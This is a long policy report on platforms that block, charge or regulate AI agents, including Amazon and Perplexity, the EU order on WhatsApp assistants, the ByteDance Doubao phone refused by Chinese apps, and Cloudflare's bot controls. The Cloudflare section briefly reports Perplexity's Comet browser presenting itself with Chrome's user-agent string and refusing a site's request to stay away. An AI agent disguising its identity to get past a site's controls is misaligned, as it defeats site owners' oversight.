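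Amazon could also lose add-on sales, because an agent told to buy a kettle can ignore the suggestions for tea, filters and a matching toaster that a person would see. Amazon also learns from what people look at and reject. If shoppers compare products in Muse, Meta learns most of that and Amazon may see only the order. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that prepares retailers' products for agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not just "the back end of the internet".

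Amazon's commercial motives don't make its security concerns false, and no public evidence shows how it weighed the two. But part of the service it wants to protect is influencing what customers buy. Someone who uses an agent to avoid sponsored listings wants to avoid Amazon's "curated" experience. Educated Guesswork compares such agents with ad blockers, which also change how a site reaches its visitors. If a shop could hold a software maker liable whenever the software's users broke the shop's terms, a site could use the same argument against a browser that blocks ads. Unlike an ad blocker, though, a shopping agent can spend its user's money.

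### Amazon's own agents

Amazon has been building its own shopping assistant while blocking outside ones. Its chatbot Rufus summarised reviews and suggested products to customers who clicked an icon. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers some searches typed into the main search bar with AI-written comparisons and suggestions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Customers now get the new assistant by default. Because Amazon blocks outside agents, anyone who wants an AI agent to shop on the site has to use Amazon's own, and Amazon also sells the goods and the advertising there.

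Amazon's Buy for Me, which it began testing in April 2025, shops on other companies' sites. The Amazon app shows products that Amazon doesn't sell, and when a customer asks for one, Amazon's agent buys it on the brand's site using the customer's name, address and payment details. The brand ships the product and handles returns. In January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them, including some they no longer had in stock. Amazon said it removed businesses that asked to leave.

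Amazon's statement against Perplexity said that shopping apps should respect a business's decision whether to take part. Amazon arguably meets that standard by removing shops on request, while Perplexity refused to honor such a request. But Amazon included small shops unless they objected, while it expected Perplexity to negotiate before sending an agent to its site. A small shop may not know that it needs to object until an unexpected order arrives.

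### Shops that let agents in

Unlike Amazon, Shopify, which supplies the software for millions of online shops, mostly allows shopping agents. It lets agents such as Muse search its catalogue, and in January 2026 it introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol with Google so that agents could also check out. Shopify has far less advertising income to protect than Amazon. It earns money from merchants' subscriptions and payment processing, so it gains from a sale whether the buyer started on the shop's page or in an assistant.

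In July 2025 Shopify also added a notice to its shops' robots.txt files that agents must not complete a payment without a final review by a person. This addresses mistaken purchases while still letting agents see the products. eBay went further in February 2026, changing its user agreement to ban agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Walmart agreed in October 2025 to sell through ChatGPT, although it also has an advertising business. Its online business is much smaller than Amazon's, so it has more to gain from customers who would otherwise have started their shopping on Amazon.

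Amazon can refuse agents without losing many orders as long as shoppers go to its site first. If many of them start with Muse or ChatGPT instead, the block will send their orders to Walmart and Shopify's merchants. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to outside agent providers and expected to work with some of them eventually. He complained that their agents often got prices and delivery dates wrong. These errors happen partly because the agents have to read web pages instead of receiving the data directly.

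## WhatsApp: a ban on rival assistants, then a fee, then an EU order

In January 2026, before Amazon blocked Muse, Meta had itself removed other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp, leaving only Meta AI. When regulators objected, Meta offered to let the rivals back for a fee on every message. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while an investigation continues. The Commission had to decide how high WhatsApp's fee could be before it amounted to a refusal, a question that the dispute over JPMorgan's data fees had left unresolved.

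### How an assistant works inside WhatsApp

The WhatsApp for Business API lets companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp. A hotel can use it to confirm a booking, and its staff or software can answer the guest's questions about parking. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to Schrepel's (2026) analysis of the Commission's decision, *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*.

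AI companies used the same interface to offer chatbots. Each set up a WhatsApp number that anyone could message. Meta passed the user's message to the company's server, a language model wrote an answer, and the server sent it back through the API. People could use the assistant without installing another app. The Spanish assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025.

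The API is better suited to assistants that answer questions than to ones that message users first. Meta (2026) explains in its price guide that a business can send free-form messages only in the 24 hours after a user's latest message. At other times it has to use a template and usually pay for it. Replies within the 24 hours, which Meta calls service messages, were free for every business from November 2024. An assistant could answer any number of questions at no charge, but it needed a paid template to tell a user who had not written for two days that a train was cancelled.

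Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and doesn't use the API, so the API's terms and prices don't apply to it.

### From a ban to a fee

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the WhatsApp API's terms to ban general-purpose assistants. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. It covers services whose main product is the AI itself. A hotel can still use an AI agent to take bookings, but an AI company can't run a WhatsApp number where people ask an AI anything. Meta decides the cases in between, according to *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026* (Sarram, 2025). Sarram's company sells the kind of agents that the terms allow.

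Meta said the API was meant to "help businesses provide customer support and send relevant updates", as quoted in PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. Meta also said chatbots had burdened its systems with extra messages and needed a different kind of support.

Italy's competition authority acted first, beginning proceedings for an urgent order on 25 November and telling Meta in December to suspend the ban. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers in January, then announced that from 16 February it would charge $0.0691 for each reply an assistant sent to those numbers, according to ChatAI's *Meta to Charge Developers for AI Chatbots on WhatsApp in Italy*.

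The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) lists the complainants as the Californian company behind the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal account of its case against the company, and said it might issue an interim order.

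On 4 March Meta announced that it would readmit rival assistants in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. It argued that this removed "the need for any immediate intervention" (quoted in Thurrott's *AI Chatbots Can Come Back to WhatsApp, If They Pay*). The European Commission set out further objections in *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, dated 15 April. It concluded provisionally that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and extended the case to Italy. Crofts (2026) reported in *WhatsApp suspends AI chatbot fee* that Meta had suspended the fee for a month from 13 May to allow time for talks. The talks did not produce a settlement in time, and on 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025 within five working days.

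### What the fee would cost a small provider

The fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country. Suppose a small provider has 10,000 users in Europe, and each receives 100 replies a month, a little over three a day:

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 replies a month

1,000,000 × €0.0490 = €49,000 a month

1,000,000 × €0.1323 = €132,300 a month

That is between €4.90 and €13.23 for each user. If only one user in twenty pays for the assistant, each paying user has to bring in between €98 and €265 a month to cover Meta's fee alone. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers one question with three messages, for which the provider pays three times. A provider could save money by putting the whole answer in one long message, but a one-word reply would still cost as much to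 send as a long one.

The provider must also pay for its language model. Meta estimates in its price guide that other companies' AI costs about 2 US cents a message for simpler models and about 9 for more complex ones. Sarram puts the European fee at roughly 6 to 15 US cents, so a provider using a simple model would have paid Meta at least three times what it spent on the AI.

Meta also sells businesses its own AI agent, which answers their customers on WhatsApp. Since August 2026, Meta has charged about 4 to 5 cents a message, which covers both the AI and the delivery. Even the lowest European fee for delivering a rival's message was higher than that. The two products have different buyers, and Meta may be pricing its agent low to attract businesses. Still, it is hard to believe that delivering a text message costs Meta close to 6 cents.

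### Why the Commission treated the fee as a refusal

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The Commission found that Meta had dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe explains that this finding rests on WhatsApp's large user base and on network effects, which make it hard for a new app to attract people because they stay on the one their contacts use.

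Dominance alone doesn't oblige a company to serve its rivals. In its shopping case, Google invoked the condition that a facility must be indispensable to rivals, which comes from a strict test in *Bronner*, a 1998 Court of Justice ruling. WhatsApp probably isn't indispensable to ChatGPT, which people can reach through its own app and website.

The Commission avoided the indispensability condition by relying on *Android Auto*, a February 2025 ruling about Google's software for car screens. In that case, the Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it developed for others to use, even if the platform is not indispensable. Meta had built the API for outside businesses and had let assistants use it for years. The Commission therefore wrote that "access does not need to be indispensable" and asked whether the ban departed from normal competition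 and could exclude rivals.

Schrepel compared the decision with other cases on access to a dominant company's facilities, going back to 1974, and says it is the first Commission decision to take that route. In earlier cases where a company had stopped supplying an existing customer, the Commission and the courts treated the past supply as one factor within the stricter test, whereas in the WhatsApp decision the Commission used it to help decide which test applied. Steptoe, writing before the full text came out, expected the main investigation to depend on whether the API is "genuinely indispensable". If the EU courts agree that this is the deciding question, Meta's position would be much stronger.

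Finally, the decision treated the fee like the ban, calling it "equivalent to a refusal to provide access". Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors". On this reasoning, a fee amounts to a refusal if rivals can't pay it and stay in business on the platform. Ribera gave no figures, and Schrepel notes that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful.

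This test identifies an owner that replaces a ban with a prohibitive price, as Meta appears to have done. It is less helpful for a moderate fee. Many assistants earn nothing from most of their users, so even a fee that only covered Meta's costs could drive some of them out. Calling that a refusal would be odd, since the assistants' business model would be as much to blame as Meta's price. Comparing the fee with what Meta charges other businesses for the same kind of message would avoid this problem. Until October 2026, Meta charged those businesses nothing for such messages.

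### Meta's arguments

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

The first is strongest for the largest companies. OpenAI and Microsoft can reach people through their own apps, and Microsoft can also use Windows. A start-up such as Luzia, which found its users in WhatsApp, would have to persuade them to install a new app while Meta AI stayed in one they already opened every day. The Commission was concerned that if Meta AI gained users and data while its rivals were locked out, a ruling several years later might not undo the advantage.

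Meta's argument about technical strain is hard to reconcile with its offer in March to carry the same messages for a fee. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a fee can pay for extra servers or discourage heavy use. But Meta was charging hotels and airlines nothing for replies that used the same system. Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for the changes, and that the order only required it to return to its earlier practice.

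Meta also objected on grounds of fairness, complaining that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This was misleading in June, because those businesses paid for marketing and other templates but not for ordinary replies. It became more accurate on 1 October 2026, when Meta started charging all businesses for replies. AI assistants are exempt in the countries the order covers, so a hotel there now pays to answer a guest whom OpenAI can answer for free.

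The Commission could use the new general charge as a benchmark for a lawful fee. Meta's guide estimates that charge at 0.68 US cents a reply in Brazil, where AI Productivity reported a rate of 6.25 cents for AI providers, about nine times as much. European rates differ, but the Commission could make the same comparison in each country.

Free access for everyone is also blunter than the Commission's later order on Google's search data, which can let Google charge very large recipients more. Schrepel found no earlier abuse-of-dominance order in which the Commission set a zero price. The advantage of a zero price as a temporary measure is that small providers can return without waiting for someone to calculate Meta's costs.

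Dominant companies usually argue that a duty to share discourages them from investing. In its decision, the Commission replied that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access". That is true of this API, but the reasoning gives other companies an incentive never to open an interface to agents, as American law also does.

### A provisional order under appeal

The Commission has found only that Meta broke the law "at first sight", and it must still prove its case to the full standard. It issued the order because it saw a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition before the investigation ends. The investigation has no deadline, but the order expires in June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

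The Commission has issued only one earlier interim order under the current rules. In 2019, it told the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in contracts with six major customers. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* reports that Broadcom settled about a year after the formal investigation began. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) misdates the Broadcom order to 2009, and some outlets repeated the mistake. Austin Globe's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*, for example, called the WhatsApp order the first in 17 years.

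Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The law firm Steptoe points to an encouraging precedent for Meta. In 2001 the Commission issued an interim order against the data company IMS Health under older rules. The court suspended the order within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order.

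Access is free again in the meantime. Meta's policy page, as updated on 15 October 2026, allows AI providers to answer users throughout the European Economic Area and lists no charge since 13 May. The free month that Meta offered for talks has continued under the order. Providers still have to decide whether to rebuild services that Meta could block or charge for again if a court allows it.

### Access outside Europe

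Meta permits general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. Brazil's competition authority, which estimates that WhatsApp has more than 150 million users there, suspended the ban in January 2026. Meta got that ruling overturned and told developers to stop offering assistants, according to ContentGrip's *Meta starts charging for WhatsApp AI bots in Italy*. Since 11 March, however, Meta's policy has allowed assistants in Brazil for a fee.

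Türkiye's competition board gave Meta one month to open WhatsApp to rival chatbots, as Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye opens probe into Meta's AI practices, imposes interim measure* (2026) reported in June. Meta's page lists free access in Türkiye from 15 October. The ban remains in the United States, Mexico and most other countries. An assistant's provider can therefore serve users with Italian phone numbers for free, must pay to serve those with Brazilian numbers and may not serve those with American numbers.

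## The Doubao phone: an agent that works the screen and the apps that refuse it

Assistants on WhatsApp relied on an API, so Meta could remove them by changing its terms. An agent that controls the phone needs no API, because it can operate apps through the screen, as the phone's owner would. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched such an agent on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone on 1 December 2025. Several of China's largest apps blocked it within days, and by October 2026 the companies behind more than 150 apps had formally refused to let it operate them. In Europe the obstacle was the operating system, and the European Commission has ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants.

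### Control through the operating system

ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant is an agent that shares its name with the company's chatbot. According to Lv, Li and Zheng, in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, ZTE gave it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally keep for their own system software. This let the assistant read the screen and simulate touches without an app's cooperation. Like other screen-driving agents, it works from an image of each screen, which the phone sends to ByteDance's cloud. A model there chooses the next tap, and the app responds to the simulated tap as it would to a finger.

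In the official demonstration, the assistant compared prices across competing shopping apps and booked restaurants. It worked in Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, three of the biggest shopping apps, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Perplexity's Comet, by comparison, works inside one browser.

Other phone agents get similar powers from accessibility services, which Android provides for people who can't easily use a touchscreen. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones in which agents with permission to use these services could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones left the permission on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

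### What the apps did and what ByteDance withdrew

By 3 December, users were reporting that WeChat had logged them out when the assistant tried to run it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat is Tencent's messaging app, which people in China also use to pay, shop and make bookings. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have set off its existing security controls. Two large state banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told customers in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay blocked the phone too.

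ByteDance disabled the assistant's control of WeChat, according to a digest of Caixin Global's article. It then restricted the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity, as 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) reports.

The phone remained useful for many other tasks. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026), in the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, reported that ByteDance and ZTE had sold tens of thousands of the phones and that 90% of frequently used apps came to support the assistant. The article is favourable to ByteDance and gives no source for the 90%, which may include apps that never blocked the assistant.

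### How an app says no

ByteDance released a consumer version on 14 September 2026, and two days later Nubia began selling a new phone that runs it, the NaviX Ultra, from 5,999 yuan. Operating other apps was now a beta feature. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), rules under which app developers can permit or forbid the assistant's actions, and opened a 30-day consultation.

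During those 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). So owners of the first phone lost functions they had been using for months. Some told 闫 that they had got out of the habit of ordering taxis and meals by hand. After the consultation, ByteDance reversed the default and began extending the assistant to apps whose developers had not replied, in order of risk.

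A developer declines by filling in a form or emailing ByteDance. It can refuse everything or set rules for particular pages and actions. For example, a social network could let the assistant read posts but not publish or delete them. ByteDance promises to act on a late refusal within three working days and updates its list every Wednesday, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*.

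The refusal overrides the user's wishes, so the owner can still open Taobao and tap through it by hand but can't authorise the assistant to do so. Under the protocol, the phone's system software checks the app's rules and the user's permission before each action, and keeps a record. That is stronger than robots.txt, which a bot can ignore. But ByteDance and its hardware partner control the software that enforces the rules, so an app's developer has to trust them or keep its own blocks in place. The published list covers only the two Nubia phones.

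### Which apps refused

ByteDance first counted 151 refusals on 14 October 2026, then updated the list twice that day to reach 155. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) gives the breakdown by owner:

| Owner, with affiliates | Apps | Kinds of app or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, the game *Honor of Kings*, the AI assistant Yuanbao |
| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Gaode Map, the AI assistant Qwen |
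| Kuaishou | 14 | Short video and AI video |
| Meituan | 11 | Food delivery and local services |
| Ezviz | 7 | Home security |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, banks, the three big telecom operators |

Tencent and Alibaba account for 89 of the 155, or 57%. The true figures may be higher, because ByteDance marked both companies' entries "including but not limited to" (罗, 2026, *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*).

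By 22 October the list had reached 166, with additions such as the taxi app Didi and the jobs site Zhaopin. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) counted 22 new apps, but the total rose by less because ByteDance merged the financial apps into one entry. ByteDance now keeps the assistant out of banking, payment and lending apps whether or not their owners object.

An app's security controls can also lock out the phone's owner. On 24 September, people with a NaviX Ultra reported that Tencent's *Honor of Kings* had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant had not interacted with Tencent's game systems, and the cause remains unconfirmed. If Tencent's software was reacting to the phone itself, owners lost access to the game even if they were willing to play it by hand.

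### A security problem and a fight over traffic

According to Sacks, banks could not distinguish the assistant's taps from the customer's, which left openings for fraud. It is also unclear who should pay when a customer's authorised agent sends money to a thief. In a video that spread widely in China, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. Other users then tried it and found card balances and bills exposed in the same way.

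ByteDance said the assistant needs the user's authorisation, does not act on payments or identity checks, and does not store screen content in the cloud for training. These limits are useful, but they don't stop a balance from appearing on someone else's tablet, which involves neither payment nor training. The user also can't give authorisation for everyone affected. If the assistant reads a group chat, it may send ByteDance's cloud images of messages from people who never agreed to this.

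ByteDance's defenders attributed the blocks to commercial self-interest. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". An owner who asks the phone to find the cheapest kettle doesn't have to look at any shop's advertisements. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, expects agents to reduce the time people spend in apps, which would threaten the apps' revenue. He suggests that apps could charge for interfaces or share revenue with agents.

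ByteDance's list gives no reasons, and the balance between the two motives probably varies by type of app. Security is enough to explain the banks' refusals, and ByteDance has since accepted that reason and withdrawn from finance altogether. Games have to stop players from using software to cheat. Rival AI assistants face less risk from fraud. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, interprets the refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi as a contest over control, since Doubao could otherwise use their apps to do its own tasks.

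Taobao's motive is harder to judge. The protocol would have let it open its search pages to agents and close its checkout, which would have avoided most of the risk to customers' money, but Taobao refused entirely. That is consistent with protecting its traffic, though a cautious company might also refuse a competitor's month-old protocol.

ByteDance also stands to gain traffic. Its assistant can operate Douyin, ByteDance's video and shopping app, but Taobao and Pinduoduo are closed to it. In one ByteDance demonstration, a user points the camera at a room and asks for a matching cabinet under 1,000 yuan. As with Muse and Amazon, the user may never learn which shops the assistant couldn't check. Sacks mentions a proposal to regulate agents as gatekeepers under China's antitrust law, which could stop Doubao from directing shoppers to Douyin.

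### Agents inside the big apps

WeChat and Meituan have been building agents that work only inside their own apps, according to 闫. Alipay's Zhixiabao portal lets agents order food or use financial services through the small programs that run within Alipay. The company that owns the app decides what an agent may do and already knows who the customer is. This avoids much of the security problem, but an agent confined to one company's app can't check whether a competitor sells the same product for less.

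An app that refuses Doubao may still accept other outside agents. Gaode Map, an Alibaba app on the October list, supports MCP, so agents can use the functions its developer chooses to offer. In *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻) said that agreed interfaces make permissions and responsibility clear but take companies a long time to negotiate, while operating the screen works almost everywhere but runs into the apps' defences.

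Phone makers have similar interests. According to Caixin Global's digest, ByteDance approached several of them, but most would not give it such deep access, partly because they were developing their own assistants. ZTE had less to lose, since its share of the smartphone market had fallen to 1.5% by 2019.

### Whose consent counts in China

On the day the M153 went on sale, a Chinese standards body for cloud computing published agent security guidelines under which an agent must not get past another app's verification by imitating the user. Lv and colleagues link the guidelines to "dual authorisation", the idea that an agent needs permission from both the user and the app, and note that setting up a mechanism for this would take time.

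Five legal scholars quoted by 闫 would let the user decide whether an agent can access an app. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University argues that requiring the app's permission as well would restrict everyday use and raise the industry's costs. Zhai Wei, a competition lawyer in Shanghai, reasons that Chinese law lets people move their personal data between apps, so access across apps carries out the user's wishes and needs no approval from the app. That argument is stronger for reading data than for placing orders. The American right to bank data similarly doesn't let an agent move money. A right to one's own data also doesn't obviously extend to a friend's messages.

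In practice, ByteDance's protocol comes close to dual authorisation. The user must agree, and the app is now assumed to give permission unless it has refused.

Sacks reported in March 2026 that regulators were watching how the phone worked in public before deciding whether to intervene. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University has proposed standards, possibly compulsory, under which an agent would hand control back to the user before a risky step such as a transfer. In October, Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told CCTV that the authorities still needed to provide guidance for SAEP to become an industry standard.

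### Europe's order to open Android

ByteDance gained access to the operating system through a deal with ZTE, but apps then refused its agent. In Europe, Google controls Android and has kept several Android functions almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competitors free and effective access to the Android features its own services use. The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants, and issued a binding decision on 16 July.

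The European Commission lists 11 features that Google must open. They include the wake word that starts an assistant, the contents of the screen, and the ability to keep working in the background. Two of the features let an assistant act inside other apps:

- With structured integration, an app's developer declares tasks such as "send a message", and an assistant can request them. Both the app and the user choose which tasks to make available.
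- With screen automation, the assistant works an app in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. It could read a shopping list in one app and order each item in a supermarket's app.

Screen automation is much like what the Doubao assistant does. The Commission requires the user's consent for it, but its published explanation doesn't cover whether an app may refuse. A shop such as Amazon, which already refuses agents that operate the screen, might therefore try to block them on Android too.

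Google must open the features for free on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. Most of the features must be ready by 1 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the Commission can't impose fines in this kind of proceeding because such proceedings specify a duty rather than punish a breach.

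Google may require assistants to pass a security and privacy certification before they can use five sensitive features, including both ways of acting inside apps. It must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027 and decide on each application within four weeks. Independent bodies will also certify assistants, but Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that Google approves those bodies. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The article objects that conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are too vague for the Commission to check. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over who benefits. Some screening is justified for software that can read a bank balance, but these rules make a rival's access to Android depend partly on Google's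 judgement of its security.

Google objects that the decision opens Android too far. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, the company said assistants already had safe access, with phone makers helping to vet them, and that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without those safeguards. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) made the case on behalf of Google's Android security team in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They warned of fraud, malware and privacy breaches, according to MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026), and wanted Google and the phone makers to keep control of vetting and enforcement.

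The bank balances exposed in China support the worry about deep access. But much of that risk comes from letting any agent read the screen, which Gemini can already do. The certification scheme also gives Google much of the control it asked for. Google has appealed both this order and the one on search data to the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

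Apple has a similar dispute with the Commission over a new version of its assistant, Siri AI. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple proposed an intermediary on the phone that would give other assistants safe access to the same functions, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals. The Commission said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards. It also said Apple had asked for a blanket exemption, which the Commission refused.

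## Cloudflare: identity checks, permission files and payment for automated visitors

Amazon, Meta and the Chinese app companies decided which agents could use their own services. Most website owners don't have the staff to examine automated visitors, and many leave the job to the network company Cloudflare. Requests for pages on its customers' websites reach Cloudflare's machines first. Cloudflare filters out attacks, answers from a stored copy where it can, and forwards the rest to the website's server. It can therefore turn an agent away or demand payment before the website receives anything. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026) puts Cloudflare's share at more than 20% of web domains, so a change in its settings can affect agents across much of the web.

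### A voluntary file from 1994

Site owners have traditionally set rules for automated visitors in robots.txt, a text file introduced in 1994. It names crawlers, the programs that visit pages to copy or index them, and lists the parts of the site they should not enter. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the major search engines have consistently obeyed the file, while scrapers often ignore it. Search engines and websites both benefit when people find the site, but scraper operators only want the data.

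The file works poorly for agents because it covers little more than which parts of a site a program may visit. A shop can use it to ask crawlers to stay out of its checkout pages, but can't use it to say that an agent may fill a basket if the customer confirms the payment. Site owners who can't set such a rule often block all automation, including agents that would have obeyed it.

### Blocking by default

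Cloudflare began letting customers block AI crawlers with one click in July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. On 1 July 2025, it began blocking them by default on new sites unless the owner allowed them. In Cloudflare's announcement, chief executive Matthew Prince argued that publishers needed control because AI companies were using their work to generate answers without sending readers back.

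That change mainly addressed companies collecting text to train models. A year later, Lee and Becker extended the controls to agents by dividing AI visitors into three categories. Search bots build an index, training bots collect material for a model, and agents act for a person in real time, as when ChatGPT fetches a page or Claude operates a Chrome browser. From 15 September 2026, new sites would by default block agents and training bots on pages with advertisements and admit search bots everywhere. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

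Any site owner can change these settings, even on Cloudflare's free plan, but many people never change a default. If an agent can't open a recipe, its user may assume that the site's owner chose to block it, when the owner never considered whether to allow agents.

The July plan would also have affected the biggest search companies, Google, Apple and Microsoft, because each uses one crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare said that a site blocking training would block those crawlers too, and few sites would accept disappearing from Google. On 15 September, the day the rule was due to start, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with the three companies, so that sites could refuse training and stay in search results. A new agent provider can't offer websites as many visitors as these companies can, so it has much less influence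 over the category Cloudflare puts it in.

### A price for each page

Cloudflare introduced a third option besides admitting and blocking crawlers on the same day in July 2025. With pay per crawl, a site owner sets one price for every page on the site, then decides for each crawler whether to allow it free, charge it or block it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out the exchange:

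1. The crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and the price.
3. The crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to that price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and a note of the amount charged.

A crawler can save a step by naming a maximum price in its first request. If the site's price is lower, the crawler pays only the site's price. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the publisher. If the operator has no billing account with Cloudflare, the crawler can't pay, so "charge" works as a block.

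The web's designers reserved HTTP status code 402 for payments in 1992, but advertising and subscriptions paid for most pages, and card fees made tiny payments pointless. Cloudflare's pay per crawl was still in private beta in August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026).

Cloudflare has since announced a broader version for agents, the Monetization Gateway, which lets a site owner charge any caller for any resource, including a single call to an MCP tool. The caller pays through x402, an open protocol built around the same status code, usually in stablecoins (digital money tied to an ordinary currency). *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, 2026) explains that the caller needs no account with the seller because proof of payment is enough. By November the service was in closed beta for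 American sellers, and Cloudflare named the investor site Stocktwits among the first to charge agents through it. In August, Search Engine Journal had noted that no AI company had been named as a paying customer.

Another scheme, in beta since 30 September, charges AI companies for using a publisher's content instead of for visiting its site. In Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use the content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. The publisher would depend on the AI companies to report accurately.

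### What a page price does to a comparison

A shop wants to sell its kettles, so it has little reason to charge an agent for looking at them. A magazine that tests kettles sells only its reviews, so it would charge. Suppose an agent reads three independent reviews of each kettle, and the agent's provider lets it spend 30 cents on reading for each purchase. The figures below are invented, although Lohe and colleagues use 1 cent per request as an example price for an API.

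| Illustration: price per review | Reviews the agent can buy | Kettles it can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cent | 300 | 100 |
| 1 cent | 30 | 10 |
| 5 cents | 6 | 2 |

At a tenth of a cent, the price makes no practical difference. At 5 cents, the agent has to choose two kettles before reading any reviews, relying on the sellers' free descriptions. Those descriptions now count for more, even though the shops haven't paid anyone or changed a ranking.

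The provider would also have to pay 20 × $0.30 = $6 a month for a customer who makes 20 such purchases, which is 30% of a $20 subscription. To spend less, it might lower the limit, or buy reviews in bulk from a few large publishers and have its agent read only those.

Many free review sites earn a commission when a reader buys the product, which gives them a reason to review it favorably. A magazine that agents paid by the page would depend less on commissions from shops, and might survive where one funded by advertising would close. A low price could therefore improve the information agents get, if their budgets cover it.

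### Signing requests

Cloudflare can't bill a crawler unless it knows whose crawler it is. Any program can send any name in its user-agent string, so the string is not reliable identification. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, sent Chrome's user-agent string. Web Bot Auth uses a cryptographic signature instead of the name.

The agent's operator generates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in an online directory. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published one. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. In Cloudflare's example, the signature covers the name of the site, so someone who copied it couldn't use it on another site. It also expires after an hour and contains a random value that helps the site recognise a copied request.

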